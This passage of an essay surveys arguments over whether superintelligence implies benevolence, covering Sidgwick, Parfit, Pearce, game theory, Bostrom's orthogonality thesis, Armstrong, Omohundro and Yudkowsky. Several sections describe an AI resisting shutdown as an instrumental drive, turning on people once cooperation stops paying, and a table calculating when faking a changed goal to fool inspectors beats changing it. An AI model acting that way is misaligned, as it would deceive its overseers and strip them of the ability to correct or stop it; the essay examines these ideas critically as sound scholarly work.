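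Nine years later, in *Safety without alignment* (2023), Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori argued that values which developers train into an AI may fade as it develops, while its rationality can only increase, because more rational competitors would otherwise beat it. They concluded that ethics should rest on the AI's rationality, but left open what they called Hume's problem, which is whether an AI's reasoning should govern its drives or serve them. In humans the drives sometimes win. Nobody can commit suicide by holding their breath, for example, because the hindbrain takes over. They proposed trying out different designs in a closed environment where the AI can only prove theorems. This is a sensible start, but it implies that a designer has to put reason in charge. Even then, an AI that respected people's rights only to avoid contradicting itself would not be benevolent.

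### The point of view of the universe

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued for benevolence more directly. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he looked for moral principles that are self-evident to anyone who thinks about them carefully. One is that a person should not prefer a smaller good now to a greater good later merely because it comes sooner. Another is that one person's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". Sidgwick added that a rational being should aim at good generally and not just at some part of it. He concluded that each of us should care about another person's good as much as our own, except where it is smaller or harder to bring about.

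In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer explains how creatures shaped by natural selection could come to see this. He compares reasoning to an escalator that carries people further than they meant to go. People who live in groups have to justify their conduct to one another. A hunter who wants the largest share of the meat can't persuade the others by pointing out that he would get it. He has to give a reason they could accept, perhaps that he did most of the work, and then he must accept the same reason when it favours somebody else. Sooner or later someone will ask why such reasons should count only inside the tribe. Singer thinks that evolution gave people the ability to reason because it was useful locally, but that reasoning has no natural stopping point at the edge of the group.

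Sidgwick found the weakest step in his own case. He thought it was also rational for a person to put his own good first, since the difference between one person and another is real and important. An egoist can agree that his happiness matters no more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe, and then ask why he should adopt that point of view. Sidgwick had no answer that satisfied him. He called the conflict the "dualism of practical reason" and regarded it as a deep problem for ethics.

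In *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason*, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) use evolution to try to resolve Sidgwick's conflict between self-interest and equal concern for everyone. Philosophers often argue that if natural selection would have given us a belief whether or not it was true, we have little reason to trust it. The belief that I have special reason to look after myself seems to be one of these, because creatures without it would have left fewer descendants. Equal concern for strangers, however, uses up time and resources without helping to spread a person's genes, so selection should have worked against it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that evolution undermines our trust in egoism but not in Sidgwick's axiom of equal concern, and that the best explanation of why thoughtful people accept the axiom is that they see it is true.

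If this is right, it matters a great deal for the convergence claim, because a machine could also reach a belief that comes from reason and not from biology. But evolution could explain the axiom indirectly. Selection may have favoured a sense of fairness within small groups, and people may then have applied it more widely than was useful. The axiom also requires us to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what is good. An agent needs some further belief, such as that pain is bad, before the axiom gives it anything to aim at, and that belief has an obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that didn't mind injury tended to die. A defender can reply that we notice the badness of pain directly when we are in pain, and don't infer it from an evolved opinion. This is plausible for people, but it does less to show that a machine that has never felt anything would conclude that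 pain is bad.

### Parfit's man and the paperclip maker

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit uses an imaginary case to test whether reason can judge a person's aims. A man cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mildly uncomfortable one on Wednesday. He knows how much the operation will hurt, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He has made no factual mistake, and he follows his preferences perfectly. Parfit still thinks he is irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about agony.

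Some rationalists have recently extended this argument to superintelligence. Their opponents imagine a highly intelligent machine that cares only about making paperclips. The rationalists reply that if the machine could reason as well as their opponents suppose, it would see that paperclips are not worth making at the cost of everything else, just as Parfit's man would stop ignoring Tuesdays if he were fully rational. The machine would have to discover truths of mathematics and logic that nobody can observe, so it would be odd if ethics were the one subject where it failed to do so. A genius with this one blind spot is conceivable but unlikely, like a brilliant biologist who rejects evolution. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has raised a related doubt about a machine that masters moral philosophy in order to deceive people but never applies it to its own goal.

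The argument needs the broader sense of "reason", which covers the choice of goals. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, note that computer scientists usually define intelligence more narrowly, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Parfit's man may be highly intelligent in this narrow sense, since he could be very good at arranging to have his operations on Tuesdays. If intelligence also includes having sensible aims, a superintelligence has them by definition, but we need another reason to think that the machines people build will be superintelligent in this sense.

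The best reply is that even prediction takes more than consistency. Someone who expects the sun not to rise tomorrow because it has always risen before can have consistent beliefs, but nobody would call him intelligent. A mind that is good at science must therefore recognise good reasons for believing things, and the same ability may let it recognise good reasons for doing things.

therefore I care: that could be the motto of this view. But the world treats the two kinds of mistake differently. A mind that predicts badly keeps running into failures, and these push it, or the people who train it, towards better methods. A mind with a worthless aim can go on succeeding indefinitely. Only the insight itself could correct it, and whether moral belief can motivate an agent in that way is a separate dispute.

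Parfit's example also falls short of benevolence, since the pain the man ignores is his own. Sidgwick had suggested a way to connect the two by comparing concern for other people with concern for one's own future. If an egoist may ask why he should give up a pleasure for someone else's greater one, another person may ask why he should give up a pleasure now for his own greater one later. Parfit strengthened the comparison by arguing that what unites a person's life over time is less deep than it seems. An egoist can still answer that he himself will feel the pain on Tuesday, but will never feel his neighbour's.

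Even a mind that fully accepted Sidgwick's axiom might harm people. It would count everyone's welfare equally, so it could sacrifice some people whenever others gained more. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel faces this problem in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), where he looks for principles to guide the world after the singularity. He first considers maximizing happiness and growth, but concludes that the human race would probably not survive this, because people are far from maximally happy and "basically begging to be transcended". He therefore adds respect for the choices of sentient beings as a third aim.

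### Pearce on feeling another's pain

The philosopher David Pearce thinks that a truly superintelligent mind would feel its neighbour's pain, which the egoist said he would never do. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he expects such minds to descend from people who have rewritten their genes and added computer chips to their brains. He calls them "full-spectrum" superintelligences because they would understand conscious experience as well as mathematics and machinery.

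Pearce's *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, an extract from that chapter, begins with the objection that some sociopaths do well on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but don't care. Pearce replies that IQ tests ignore the ability to understand other minds, and that a sociopath knows his victim is in pain but doesn't grasp what the pain is like. Pearce counts this as an intellectual failure because the pain is as real as anything else in the world. He thinks ordinary people share it to a lesser degree, because evolution favoured creatures who felt as if the world centred on them.

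Pearce's model for something better is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched. He imagines a mind with a much more powerful form of this, which would feel every creature's pain as its own and so could not ignore it.

Whether this argument works depends on what it means to understand a pain. A doctor may know that a patient's kidney stones hurt badly. Someone who has had kidney stones knows more, because she remembers the pain, but years later she can remember it calmly. A torturer may have a vivid idea of what his victim feels and use it to choose his methods. So a mind can know a good deal about pain without wanting to stop it. Neurologists have even described patients with pain asymbolia, who report that they feel pain but are not bothered by it.

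Pearce can answer that all these people lack something. The memory is faint, the torturer imagines the pain without suffering it, and the patient with asymbolia doesn't feel the awfulness that makes pain matter. Full understanding would include that awfulness, and it is hard to see how a mind could feel it and not want it to stop. This is a good answer, but it changes the argument by making understanding require having the pain. A mind that understood everyone's suffering would then be in great pain itself, and might act simply to get relief. It could cure the sufferer, but it could also cut the link that lets the pain in, or kill the sufferer quickly. Pearce would say that a mind which cut the link had chosen ignorance and was no longer full-spectrum, which is true by his definition but gives the mind no reason to keep the link.

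The argument works only if the mind treats pain as bad wherever it occurs, not just in its own experience. Pearce regards the division between self and others as a delusion that better minds would lose. If he is right, such a mind would have no more reason to prefer its own relief to someone else's than to prefer relief in its left hand to relief in its right. But the argument then depends on a claim about the self, which is close to Parfit's, and the ability to feel other people's pain only makes that claim more vivid.

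The argument also doesn't cover many of the minds that worry people. Pearce thinks digital computers have no experiences and calls them zombies. On his own account, a zombie with the wrong program could fill the universe with misery without understanding what it was doing. G Gordon Worley III, commenting on the extract in 2019, objected that humans feel empathy because they model other people with the same machinery they use to model themselves, and that a superintelligence might model others differently. A commenter called algekalipso answered that such a mind would not be full-spectrum, but granted that an AI without consciousness could still take over the world. So Pearce's argument, if it works, describes the character of only one kind of superintelligence and doesn't show that this kind will come first or win.

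A full-spectrum mind would not necessarily want to keep people as they are. Pearce thinks it might turn a person's matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel", and he doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want meat-eating humans to go on as before.

### Why cooperation might spread

The remaining arguments do not require a mind to see any moral truth. According to them, cooperative minds do better than hostile ones, so cooperation will be common among the minds that last. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter from a book on machine ethics, Hall argues that lying, cheating and stealing benefit an agent only in the short run, and that more intelligent agents are more likely to understand this. A society whose members can trust one another is worth far more than anything a thief could take from it. Hall cites a 2006 World Bank study that estimated wealth per person at about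 $7,500 in poor countries and $439,000 in rich ones. Of the wealth in rich countries, $353,000 was "intangible", meaning mostly people's education and the value of reliable institutions.

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, thinks AIs have further reasons to behave well. They may live indefinitely, which gives them more to lose and leaves a very long time for someone to discover an old crime. They could also show one another their programs to prove they are honest. Mark Waser also relies on game theory and evolutionary ethics in *Rational Universal Benevolence* (2011). He argues that agents with very different goals all do better with allies than with enemies, and so have reason to make it a rule to cooperate with everyone.

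Goertzel relies more on selection than on calculation. He describes moderate compassion as a "universal attractor", a pattern that many different systems tend to fall into from different starting points. In a small tribe, each member is more likely to survive if the others are alive and healthy, so it helps to be kind to them even when they are not relatives. He admits that this is harder to explain in a country the size of the United States, where helping a stranger rarely benefits the helper. He answers that a large society without compassion would collapse into anarchy and then into tribes, where compassion would evolve again. He thinks that reasoning about ethics has to start from premises that nobody chose by reason, and that some premises are more likely than others to take hold, so he does not claim that reason alone leads to kindness.

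In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2010) asks whether a hostile superintelligence could last. He was responding to a talk in which Joshua Fox argued that superintelligence does not imply benevolence. Cannon doubts that a civilisation could survive long enough to acquire such powers without becoming more benevolent. He also wonders whether a mind deserves to be called superintelligent if it pursues a goal so rigidly that it destroys the conditions for pursuing it, like a chess champion who wins by wiping out chess. He says he is still undecided, and he agrees with Fox that people should design benevolence into AI rather than wait for it to appear.

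### A game between equals and unequals

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a simple game that shows when cooperation is in an agent's interest. Two agents meet repeatedly, and in each round each of them either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, an agent scores more by cheating whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both cheat.

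Repeating the game changes this. Suppose that after each round there is a 90 percent chance of another, which makes ten rounds on average. Suppose also that each agent cooperates until the other cheats, then cheats for the rest of the game. If both do this, each can expect 10 × 3 = 30 points. An agent that instead cheats from the start gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the nine further rounds it can expect, for a total of 14. Each agent cooperates to keep the other's cooperation, so neither needs to care about the other. In tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran between computer programs, the best overall was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Hall expects groups of honest AIs to prosper in the same way.

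Everything depends on how much the victim's response hurts the cheat. Between equals it brings the cheat's score down to 1 point a round. A much weaker victim may not be able to bring it down so far:

| Cheat's score per round after the victim responds | Expected total from cheating | Expected total from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the victim is an equal) | 14 | 30 |
| 2 | 23 | 30 |
| 3 | 32 | 30 |
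| 5 (the victim can do nothing) | 50 | 30 |

Once the victim can no longer push the cheat's score below 3, cheating is the better strategy however long the game goes on. A more intelligent agent would see this sooner. Greater intelligence leads to cooperation in the top row and exploitation in the bottom row, so the game does not establish a general link between reasoning well and treating others well. Fox had likewise argued that benevolence for the sake of advantage depends on others being able to watch, punish and reward.

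People who can't hurt a dishonest AI could still be safe if they could take their business to another one. If the first AI earns only 1 point a round without a given person's business, its expected total falls back to 14, and honesty again earns it more. Several competing AIs might therefore treat people well even though people could not fight any of them. That protection would disappear if the AIs agreed to divide people up, if one AI replaced all the others, or if they no longer needed anything people could offer.

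Hall answers that last worry with comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four of the more complicated doohickeys in an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. Joe spends eight hours making eight doohickeys, and you give him twelve widgets for them. He saves four hours, because the widgets would have taken him twelve. You save half an hour, because the widgets take you an hour and a half to make and the doohickeys would have taken two hours.

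The principle of comparative advantage is correct, but the stronger side gains less from trade as the gap grows. If you were a thousand times more productive than in Hall's example and Joe stayed the same, the same trade would save you 1.8 seconds a day. That would still be better than not trading. But you might also be able to take Joe's workshop and use the space for something else, and if that were worth more to you than 1.8 seconds a day, self-interest would favour taking it. Comparative advantage only shows that trading is better than leaving each other alone, and a superintelligence would have other options.

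Hall concedes much of this. He writes that AIs could differ in ability far more than people do, and that this "could negate the evolutionary pressure to reciprocal altruism". He is optimistic because he expects AI to develop slowly, with about a decade between the first truly general systems and ones significantly more capable than people, and with no single group in control. He also thinks selfishness is useful, since a community can punish or reward only an agent that wants something for itself. He expected a slow start partly because he thought early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but programming has been one of the first professional skills that AI systems have acquired.

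In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from a similar view of the incentives but reach a less comfortable conclusion. They expect human-level AIs to pursue goals that people don't share, which would put the two sides in strategic competition that could end in violence. They think existing law makes this worse, and they propose giving AIs certain legal rights to make peaceful dealings worth more to both sides. On this view, cooperation depends on rules that people have to set up while they still have something to bargain with.

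### From bargaining to caring

Defenders of the argument from selection have a better reply than comparative advantage. Evolution may have favoured kindness because it helped people survive and reproduce, but it did so by making them care about one another. A mother feeds her baby because she cares about it, not because she expects a return. If selection among AIs worked in the same way, it might produce minds that cared about their partners even when those partners could no longer punish them.

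This could happen, though competition may also remove such feelings. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, argues that in a contest between AIs, those that insist on preserving their present goals in their successors would lose to those free to build whatever successor is most powerful. He uses this to question the fear that AIs will keep fixed and dangerous goals. But the argument applies equally to kind goals, which a ruthless designer would drop as soon as they made a successor less powerful. Goertzel is hopeful for a separate reason, which is that the AIs people build will develop in contact with humans and may absorb human values, rather than being random draws from all possible minds. That is closer to Kurzweil's inheritance claim than to an argument from reason.

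Any protection from selection could also come too late. Cannon may be right that hostile superintelligences don't last, but one that destroyed itself after a century could destroy humanity in its first year. And a single AI that had eliminated its rivals would no longer face selection from them.

Cannon does give one example of people starting to treat the powerless better without being threatened by them. When Fox used horses to illustrate how little self-interest protects a weaker species, Cannon replied that the animal rights movement is gaining influence. Animals cannot punish people or refuse to trade with them, so the repeated game does not explain the change. Singer's escalator explains it better, since campaigners typically argue that suffering matters whoever feels it. But people still raise and kill billions of animals a year for food, and most of those who eat them have heard the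 argument.

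## The case that intelligence can serve any goal

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A thirsty woman can work out that there is a well behind the house, but she walks to it only because she wants water. Hume's view would explain why people can hear a good argument against eating meat and go on eating it.

Hume thought reason could correct a desire in two ways. It can show that the desired thing does not exist, as when a woman who wants water from a well learns that the well is dry, or it can show that the chosen means will not work. Once a person has the facts and the means right, he thought, there are no grounds in reason for criticising the desire. He even held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

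Hume thought that some desires are so calm that we mistake them for reason, as when we get up early to study and feel that reason moved us. He also thought that sympathy comes naturally to people, so they are not purely selfish. But if human kindness comes from human feeling, a mind without that feeling could know everything without caring about anyone.

### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom makes a similar claim about machines. His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". For example, an agent could be far more intelligent than any human and want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only instrumental rationality, and Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that forecasts of superintelligence rely on a broader kind of intelligence.

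The words "more or less" are there because some combinations can't exist. A very simple mind can't hold a very complicated goal. A highly intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. An agent may also need a certain amount of intelligence to have a goal at all, because the goal has to guide its decisions.

Hume's theory would support the thesis, but Bostrom does not depend on it. Suppose Hume was wrong, and anyone who believes that cruelty is wrong gets some desire to avoid it. A superintelligence might still have stronger desires that override this one. It might never form the belief, if skill at planning doesn't bring moral understanding. Or its makers might design it so differently from us that it has nothing like our beliefs and desires. Any one of these possibilities would be enough for the thesis to hold. Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence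 Necessarily Moral?*, likewise argues that a superintelligence with goals that are bad for humanity would usually keep them, however good its moral judgement.

### Possible minds and likely minds

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. A pack of cards can be in any order, but a new pack is nearly always in sequence because of how the factory makes it. Companies likewise shape AI systems by choosing the training data and dropping products that customers dislike. So someone could accept the thesis and still expect nearly every real AI to be kind.

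Bostrom describes ways to predict what a superintelligence will want. If competent designers give it a stable goal, it will pursue that goal. If engineers copy a human brain, the copy may keep the person's motives, though he warns that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. His thesis is therefore compatible with Kurzweil's inheritance claim, but it implies that enhanced minds will keep human values only if something other than the added intelligence preserves them.

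The thesis doesn't imply that an AI will be malicious either. An AI's final goal could be to destroy humanity, but Bostrom worries more about goals that have nothing to do with people.

His one claim about likelihood is that a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with humanlike values. That claim needs separate support, and it looks less secure now than it did in 2012, because developers train language models on human writing and have no reliable way to give such a system one simple goal.

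*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys reasons people give for not worrying about AI, including the hope that superintelligences will be benevolent because people became less violent as their cultures advanced. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, answers that Bostrom's thesis that intelligence can serve any goal directly shows that superintelligence doesn't imply benevolence. If the thesis is true, he is right that intelligence does not guarantee benevolence. But someone who extrapolates from a historical trend may claim only that benevolence is likely, and the possibility of intelligent minds that aren't benevolent does not refute that.

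### Armstrong's three steps

Bostrom argues for his thesis only briefly. Stuart Armstrong defends it at much greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He admits that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wanted to be much less efficient could hardly become or remain intelligent. A goal could also be so complicated that the agent would need twenty years each time it checked what the goal was. He therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is simple enough to use and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

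Armstrong first considers minds that could exist in theory. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes the actions it expects to earn the most reward. Its designer can attach the reward to anything measurable without changing the rest of the model. No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines a similar agent with unlimited resources whose task is to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue the same goal as well as possible. That machine would be an intelligent agent with the chosen goal.

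Armstrong defines goals through behaviour, so if an agent brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points, he counts those outcomes as its goals. This avoids the possible objection that the agent that best serves a goal may not share it, as a greedy builder may put up a better hospital than a kind one. The definition is enough to show that dangerous agents are possible, but we learn less from it about what an agent cares about for its own sake.

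Armstrong's second step concerns AI at the human level. Human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers. He argues that if engineers could build a mind as capable as a person's, they could probably give it the goals of any person who ever lived. They could also give it goals beyond the human range, because people will do almost anything as a means to something else. A clerk may file papers he cares nothing about because he needs his wages. Armstrong suggests combining the clerk and his employer in one machine, in which a simple program measures how much filing gets done and an intelligent one works for the reward. The whole machine then aims at filing. This design has a weakness, because the intelligent program is still working for the reward and might find a way to get it without filing anything. But the general point has held up so far, since researchers have trained language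 models to have harmful aims.

Armstrong considers the third step, from human-level AI to superintelligence, the most open to attack. A critic might argue that any mind that keeps improving itself ends up with one of a few goals, whatever it wanted at the start. Armstrong replies that most agents would try to prevent this. An AI that wants paperclips and builds a more intelligent successor will try to make the successor want paperclips too, so goals would have to converge despite the efforts of agents that saw it coming. He also asks why unplanned changes should make goals converge when accidents and design errors could just as easily make them diverge.

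Armstrong's other argument uses an oracle, meaning a superintelligence that only answers questions about the world. Someone could connect it to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. Before each decision, the AI would ask the oracle which option leads to the most paperclips and choose it. Together the two would act as a superintelligent paperclip maker. Armstrong concludes that anyone who rejects his thesis must believe that nobody could build an oracle.

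The oracle example separates knowing about morality from acting on it. Even if there are moral truths and the oracle knows them all, the paperclip AI never has to ask about them. A rationalist can reply that the AI and oracle together do not reason well, because the part that makes the decisions has never considered whether paperclips are worth having. That seems fair, but the pair would be just as dangerous. A rationalist could also claim that an oracle with real moral insight would refuse to help, but then it would have to care how people used its answers, and whether moral insight would make it care is the point in dispute.

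Armstrong is less convincing when he repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry, because rationalists expect benevolence to come from general reasoning, not from skill at chess. He claims only to have made the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, not to have proved it. He advises designers to work on a machine's goals directly, because they can't rely on intelligence to produce good ones.

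### Why different goals call for the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that some of a superintelligence's behaviour is predictable even if it could want almost anything, because the same means are useful for many different ends. Similarly, you can guess that a stranger would like more money without knowing what she would spend it on. Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence.

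Survival is one such means. An agent that wants something to happen in the future can usually do more to bring it about if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life. Better technology and more intelligence also help with most goals. So do matter and energy, which an agent with advanced technology could turn into almost anything.

Even a small goal can give an agent a reason to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps checking. Each check adds less certainty than the last. But if the agent wants nothing else and loses nothing by using resources, even a tiny gain in certainty is worth pursuing, so it goes on acquiring equipment for more checks.

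Other considerations can outweigh these reasons. An agent may find that its rivals have already taken the resources, or that gaining more knowledge would take more effort than it is worth. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock to settle on and then digests part of its brain. Omohundro called the tendencies "drives" and expected them in any advanced AI unless its designers counteracted them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an urge that the AI feels, when the AI may just have worked out what helps it reach its goals.

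An agent endangers people when its goal leaves them out, because it then has a reason to use the resources they live on and to remove anyone who might switch it off. Bostrom's pi calculator might cooperate with people for years because cooperation led to more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying them, it would turn on them at once. Its goal would be the same as before, and its earlier good behaviour would not have warned them.

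These examples all involve agents with lasting goals that reach into the wider world. An AI that wanted only to finish today's translation and then stop would have little use for another planet's resources. One that valued people's freedom for its own sake would still want resources, but would not want to take them by force. So the argument is strongest for open-ended goals that ignore people. Matthew Graves wrote in Skeptic in 2017 that it seems technically difficult to specify goals that are not open-ended and ambitious.

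### Why an agent would keep its goal, and when it would not

Keeping its present goal is another useful means for almost any agent, and it matters most for the convergence claim. Suppose an AI that values only paperclips is considering whether to rewrite itself to value only human welfare. If it keeps its goal, it expects to make 1,000,000 paperclips. If it becomes benevolent, it expects to make only 1,000, for hospital files, because it will use its factories to make medicines. The AI still values only paperclips when it decides, so it compares the two futures by how many paperclips they contain and keeps its goal.

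If an AI built to make paperclips became benevolent, it would presumably be glad of the change and think its old goal absurd. The AI can predict this and still have no reason to change, because its future approval would not produce any more paperclips. People judge some changes to their own values in the same way. A mother would refuse a drug that made her stop loving her children and feel content about it, because she loves them now.

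The example doesn't refute the rationalists, because it assumes that the AI judges everything, including its own goal, by how many paperclips result. A rationalist thinks that a good enough reasoner could examine the goal and see that it is not worth having. The calculation shows only what an agent would do if it lacked this insight or was not motivated by it.

Some agents have reason to change their goals. Bostrom mentions an agent with the final goal of becoming compassionate. People also choose to change their values, as when someone who doesn't especially like children decides to have one and expects to love it. For this argument, the most important reason to change goals comes from dealing with others.

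Suppose that other agents own most of the steel, can inspect the AI's goals, and trade only with agents that care about others. The AI considers adopting a mixed goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and the welfare of others. If it switched, it could get enough steel for 2,400,000 paperclips with its trading partners' help. It would use half the steel to meet other people's needs and make 1,200,000 paperclips from the rest. That is 200,000 more than it could make alone, so switching would now serve its present goal, and would also make it truly benevolent.

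The AI would do even better if it could fake the change:

| What the AI does | Paperclips it expects |
|---|---|
| Keeps its goal and works alone | 1,000,000 |
| Switches to human welfare when nobody rewards it for switching | 1,000 |
| Adopts the mixed goal and gains partners | 1,200,000 |
| Fakes the mixed goal and fools its partners | 2,400,000 |

Whether an AI should really change or only pretend to depends on how often inspectors catch pretenders and what happens to those they catch. If an AI caught pretending can still go back to working alone, really changing is better only when inspectors catch more than six in seven pretenders. If inspectors destroy the pretenders they catch, changing is better once they catch more than half.

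*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains when it makes sense for an agent to change its own goal. Usually, the agent must expect the change to serve its old goal, it must care how others will treat it, and they must be able to see at least part of what it wants. In the paper's example, an AI that wants to make paperclips has programmers who could turn it off. To win their trust, it gives half the weight in its goal to their wishes, and it later divides the weight equally between paperclips, the programmers and humanity as a whole. When it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

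This AI becomes kind for selfish reasons and remains kind when it no longer needs anyone's trust. Its intelligence also affects its final goals, because it has to be intelligent enough to see that changing them would benefit it. Miller and colleagues therefore distinguish two versions of Bostrom's thesis. In the strong version, almost any final goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. In the weak version, each of these combinations is possible in at least some environments. Their examples count only against the strong version. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change its goal. One with a few powerful rivals would probably change it somewhat. If many equally powerful AIs were struggling to survive, each might have to give up almost everything it originally wanted.

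The goals that agents adopt in this way need not be kind. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 has an advantage, because its partner will probably accept $20 rather than get nothing. Omohundro had suggested that an agent might make itself vengeful to deter attackers. Intelligence might therefore lead an agent to become trustworthy towards its allies and ruthless towards everyone else.

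A series of sensible changes can also destroy the original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker that form an alliance, and each comes to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks but hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks they would gain from peace are worth more than the paperclips they would give up. They agree, so the AI that originally wanted only paperclips now hates them. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could protect itself by accepting only changes that serve all its past goals. A benevolent AI would need this protection too, or it might bargain away its concern for people one step at a time.

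### Three routes from intelligence to kindness

Ten years earlier, in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010), Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman examined three ways in which intelligence might make an agent kinder. The agent might be kind because kindness helps it get what it wants, it might acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman concluded that these routes are either too weak or unlikely to work for a highly intelligent AI unless people deliberately design for them.

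As in the repeated game, an agent that was kind only as a means to other goals would stop being kind once people could no longer punish it. To rely on this kind of kindness, designers would have to create checks that still worked when the AI was much more capable than they were.

A lasting disposition would avoid this problem, as it does in the story about the paperclip AI and its programmers. But the AI has to acquire the disposition while it still needs people's trust, and people have to be able to tell a real change from a fake one. An AI that became powerful very quickly might skip that stage. Designers would therefore need to make its goals open to inspection early.

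If an AI valued human welfare for its own sake, people would not need power over it, but it is unclear why intelligence would give it that value. In the talk that Cannon was answering, Fox argued that an AI with a simple goal might use up things that people value. He thought a complex goal would probably be bad for people too, because humanity could survive in very few of the enormous number of possible arrangements of the universe's atoms. That would be a strong reason to expect disaster if the AI's goal were chosen at random from those arrangements. Designers don't choose at random, so the argument is better as a warning that they have to choose carefully than as an estimate of how likely they are to fail.

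Cannon objected that a superintelligence might be more flexible than Fox assumed, because minds often contain competing goals and even existing computer programs adjust their behaviour to the context. Cannon is probably right that real AI will be messier than an imaginary paperclip maker, but a mind whose goals can shift may shift away from kindness as easily as towards it. Mark Waser responded to the debate in 2011 with the paper *Wisdom Does Imply Benevolence*. Replacing "intelligence" with "wisdom" makes the claim easier to defend, since most people would call a mind wise only if it already had good aims.

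### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known people warning about AI, but in 1997 he argued for building a superintelligence as soon as possible. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes his reasoning. He didn't know whether life had any meaning, but he thought he could ignore the possibility that it had none, because then building a superintelligence would be no worse than doing anything else. If life did have meaning, working out what it was seemed too hard for humans, so they needed a superintelligence to do it.

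This argument begins with a short calculation. Let *p* be the chance that life has meaning, and let *D* be how much good a superintelligence would do if life has meaning. If life has no meaning, building the superintelligence makes no difference, so the expected gain is *p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × 0, or simply *pD*. This is positive whenever *D* is positive, however small *p* is. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that *D* is positive.

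Yudkowsky once assumed that a superintelligence would do what was right. He thought that anyone who expected it to wipe out humanity must believe either that this would be right or that nothing was right. He overlooked the possibility that it would do so even though it was wrong. He says this was because he thought of "should" as a kind of pure force that would bind any mind that worked out what it should do. He later realised that even if some reasoning could compel every possible mind, it might not lead to what humans mean by "right".

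Yudkowsky had expected a superintelligence to find a procedure for discovering morality. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, he argues that it would need an earlier procedure to find that one, and so on back to whatever its programmers wrote. If they had no idea how to look for moral answers, they could not have written a program that looked for them.

The first human beings already had sympathy, and probably some sense of fairness, when they began to reason about how to treat one another. A rationalist can reply that nobody wrote moral philosophy into them either, and their descendants still developed it. But their example doesn't show what reasoning would produce in a mind that started without these feelings.

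By 2001 Yudkowsky was treating benevolence as something that people have to design. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) discusses the features an AI would need to help people and not harm them. He rejects safeguards that work only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, because they would fail in the long run. He still hoped that intelligence could help make an AI moral. His ideal AI would understand friendliness well enough to do the right thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was. This ideal is more modest than his earlier view, because the designers first have to make the AI care about getting friendliness right.

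By March 2023 Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic. He wrote in Time magazine that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. Michael Shermer quotes the passage in Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*. This prediction requires much more than rejecting the 1997 view. Even if intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, bad ones may still be unlikely, so Yudkowsky also needs evidence about how people will build AI and how well they can control its goals.

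### Shermer's optimism and Torres's reply

Shermer, the founding publisher of Skeptic, thinks such fears are exaggerated. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, published in Scientific American in 2017, he gave four reasons, none of which is that intelligence makes a mind benevolent.

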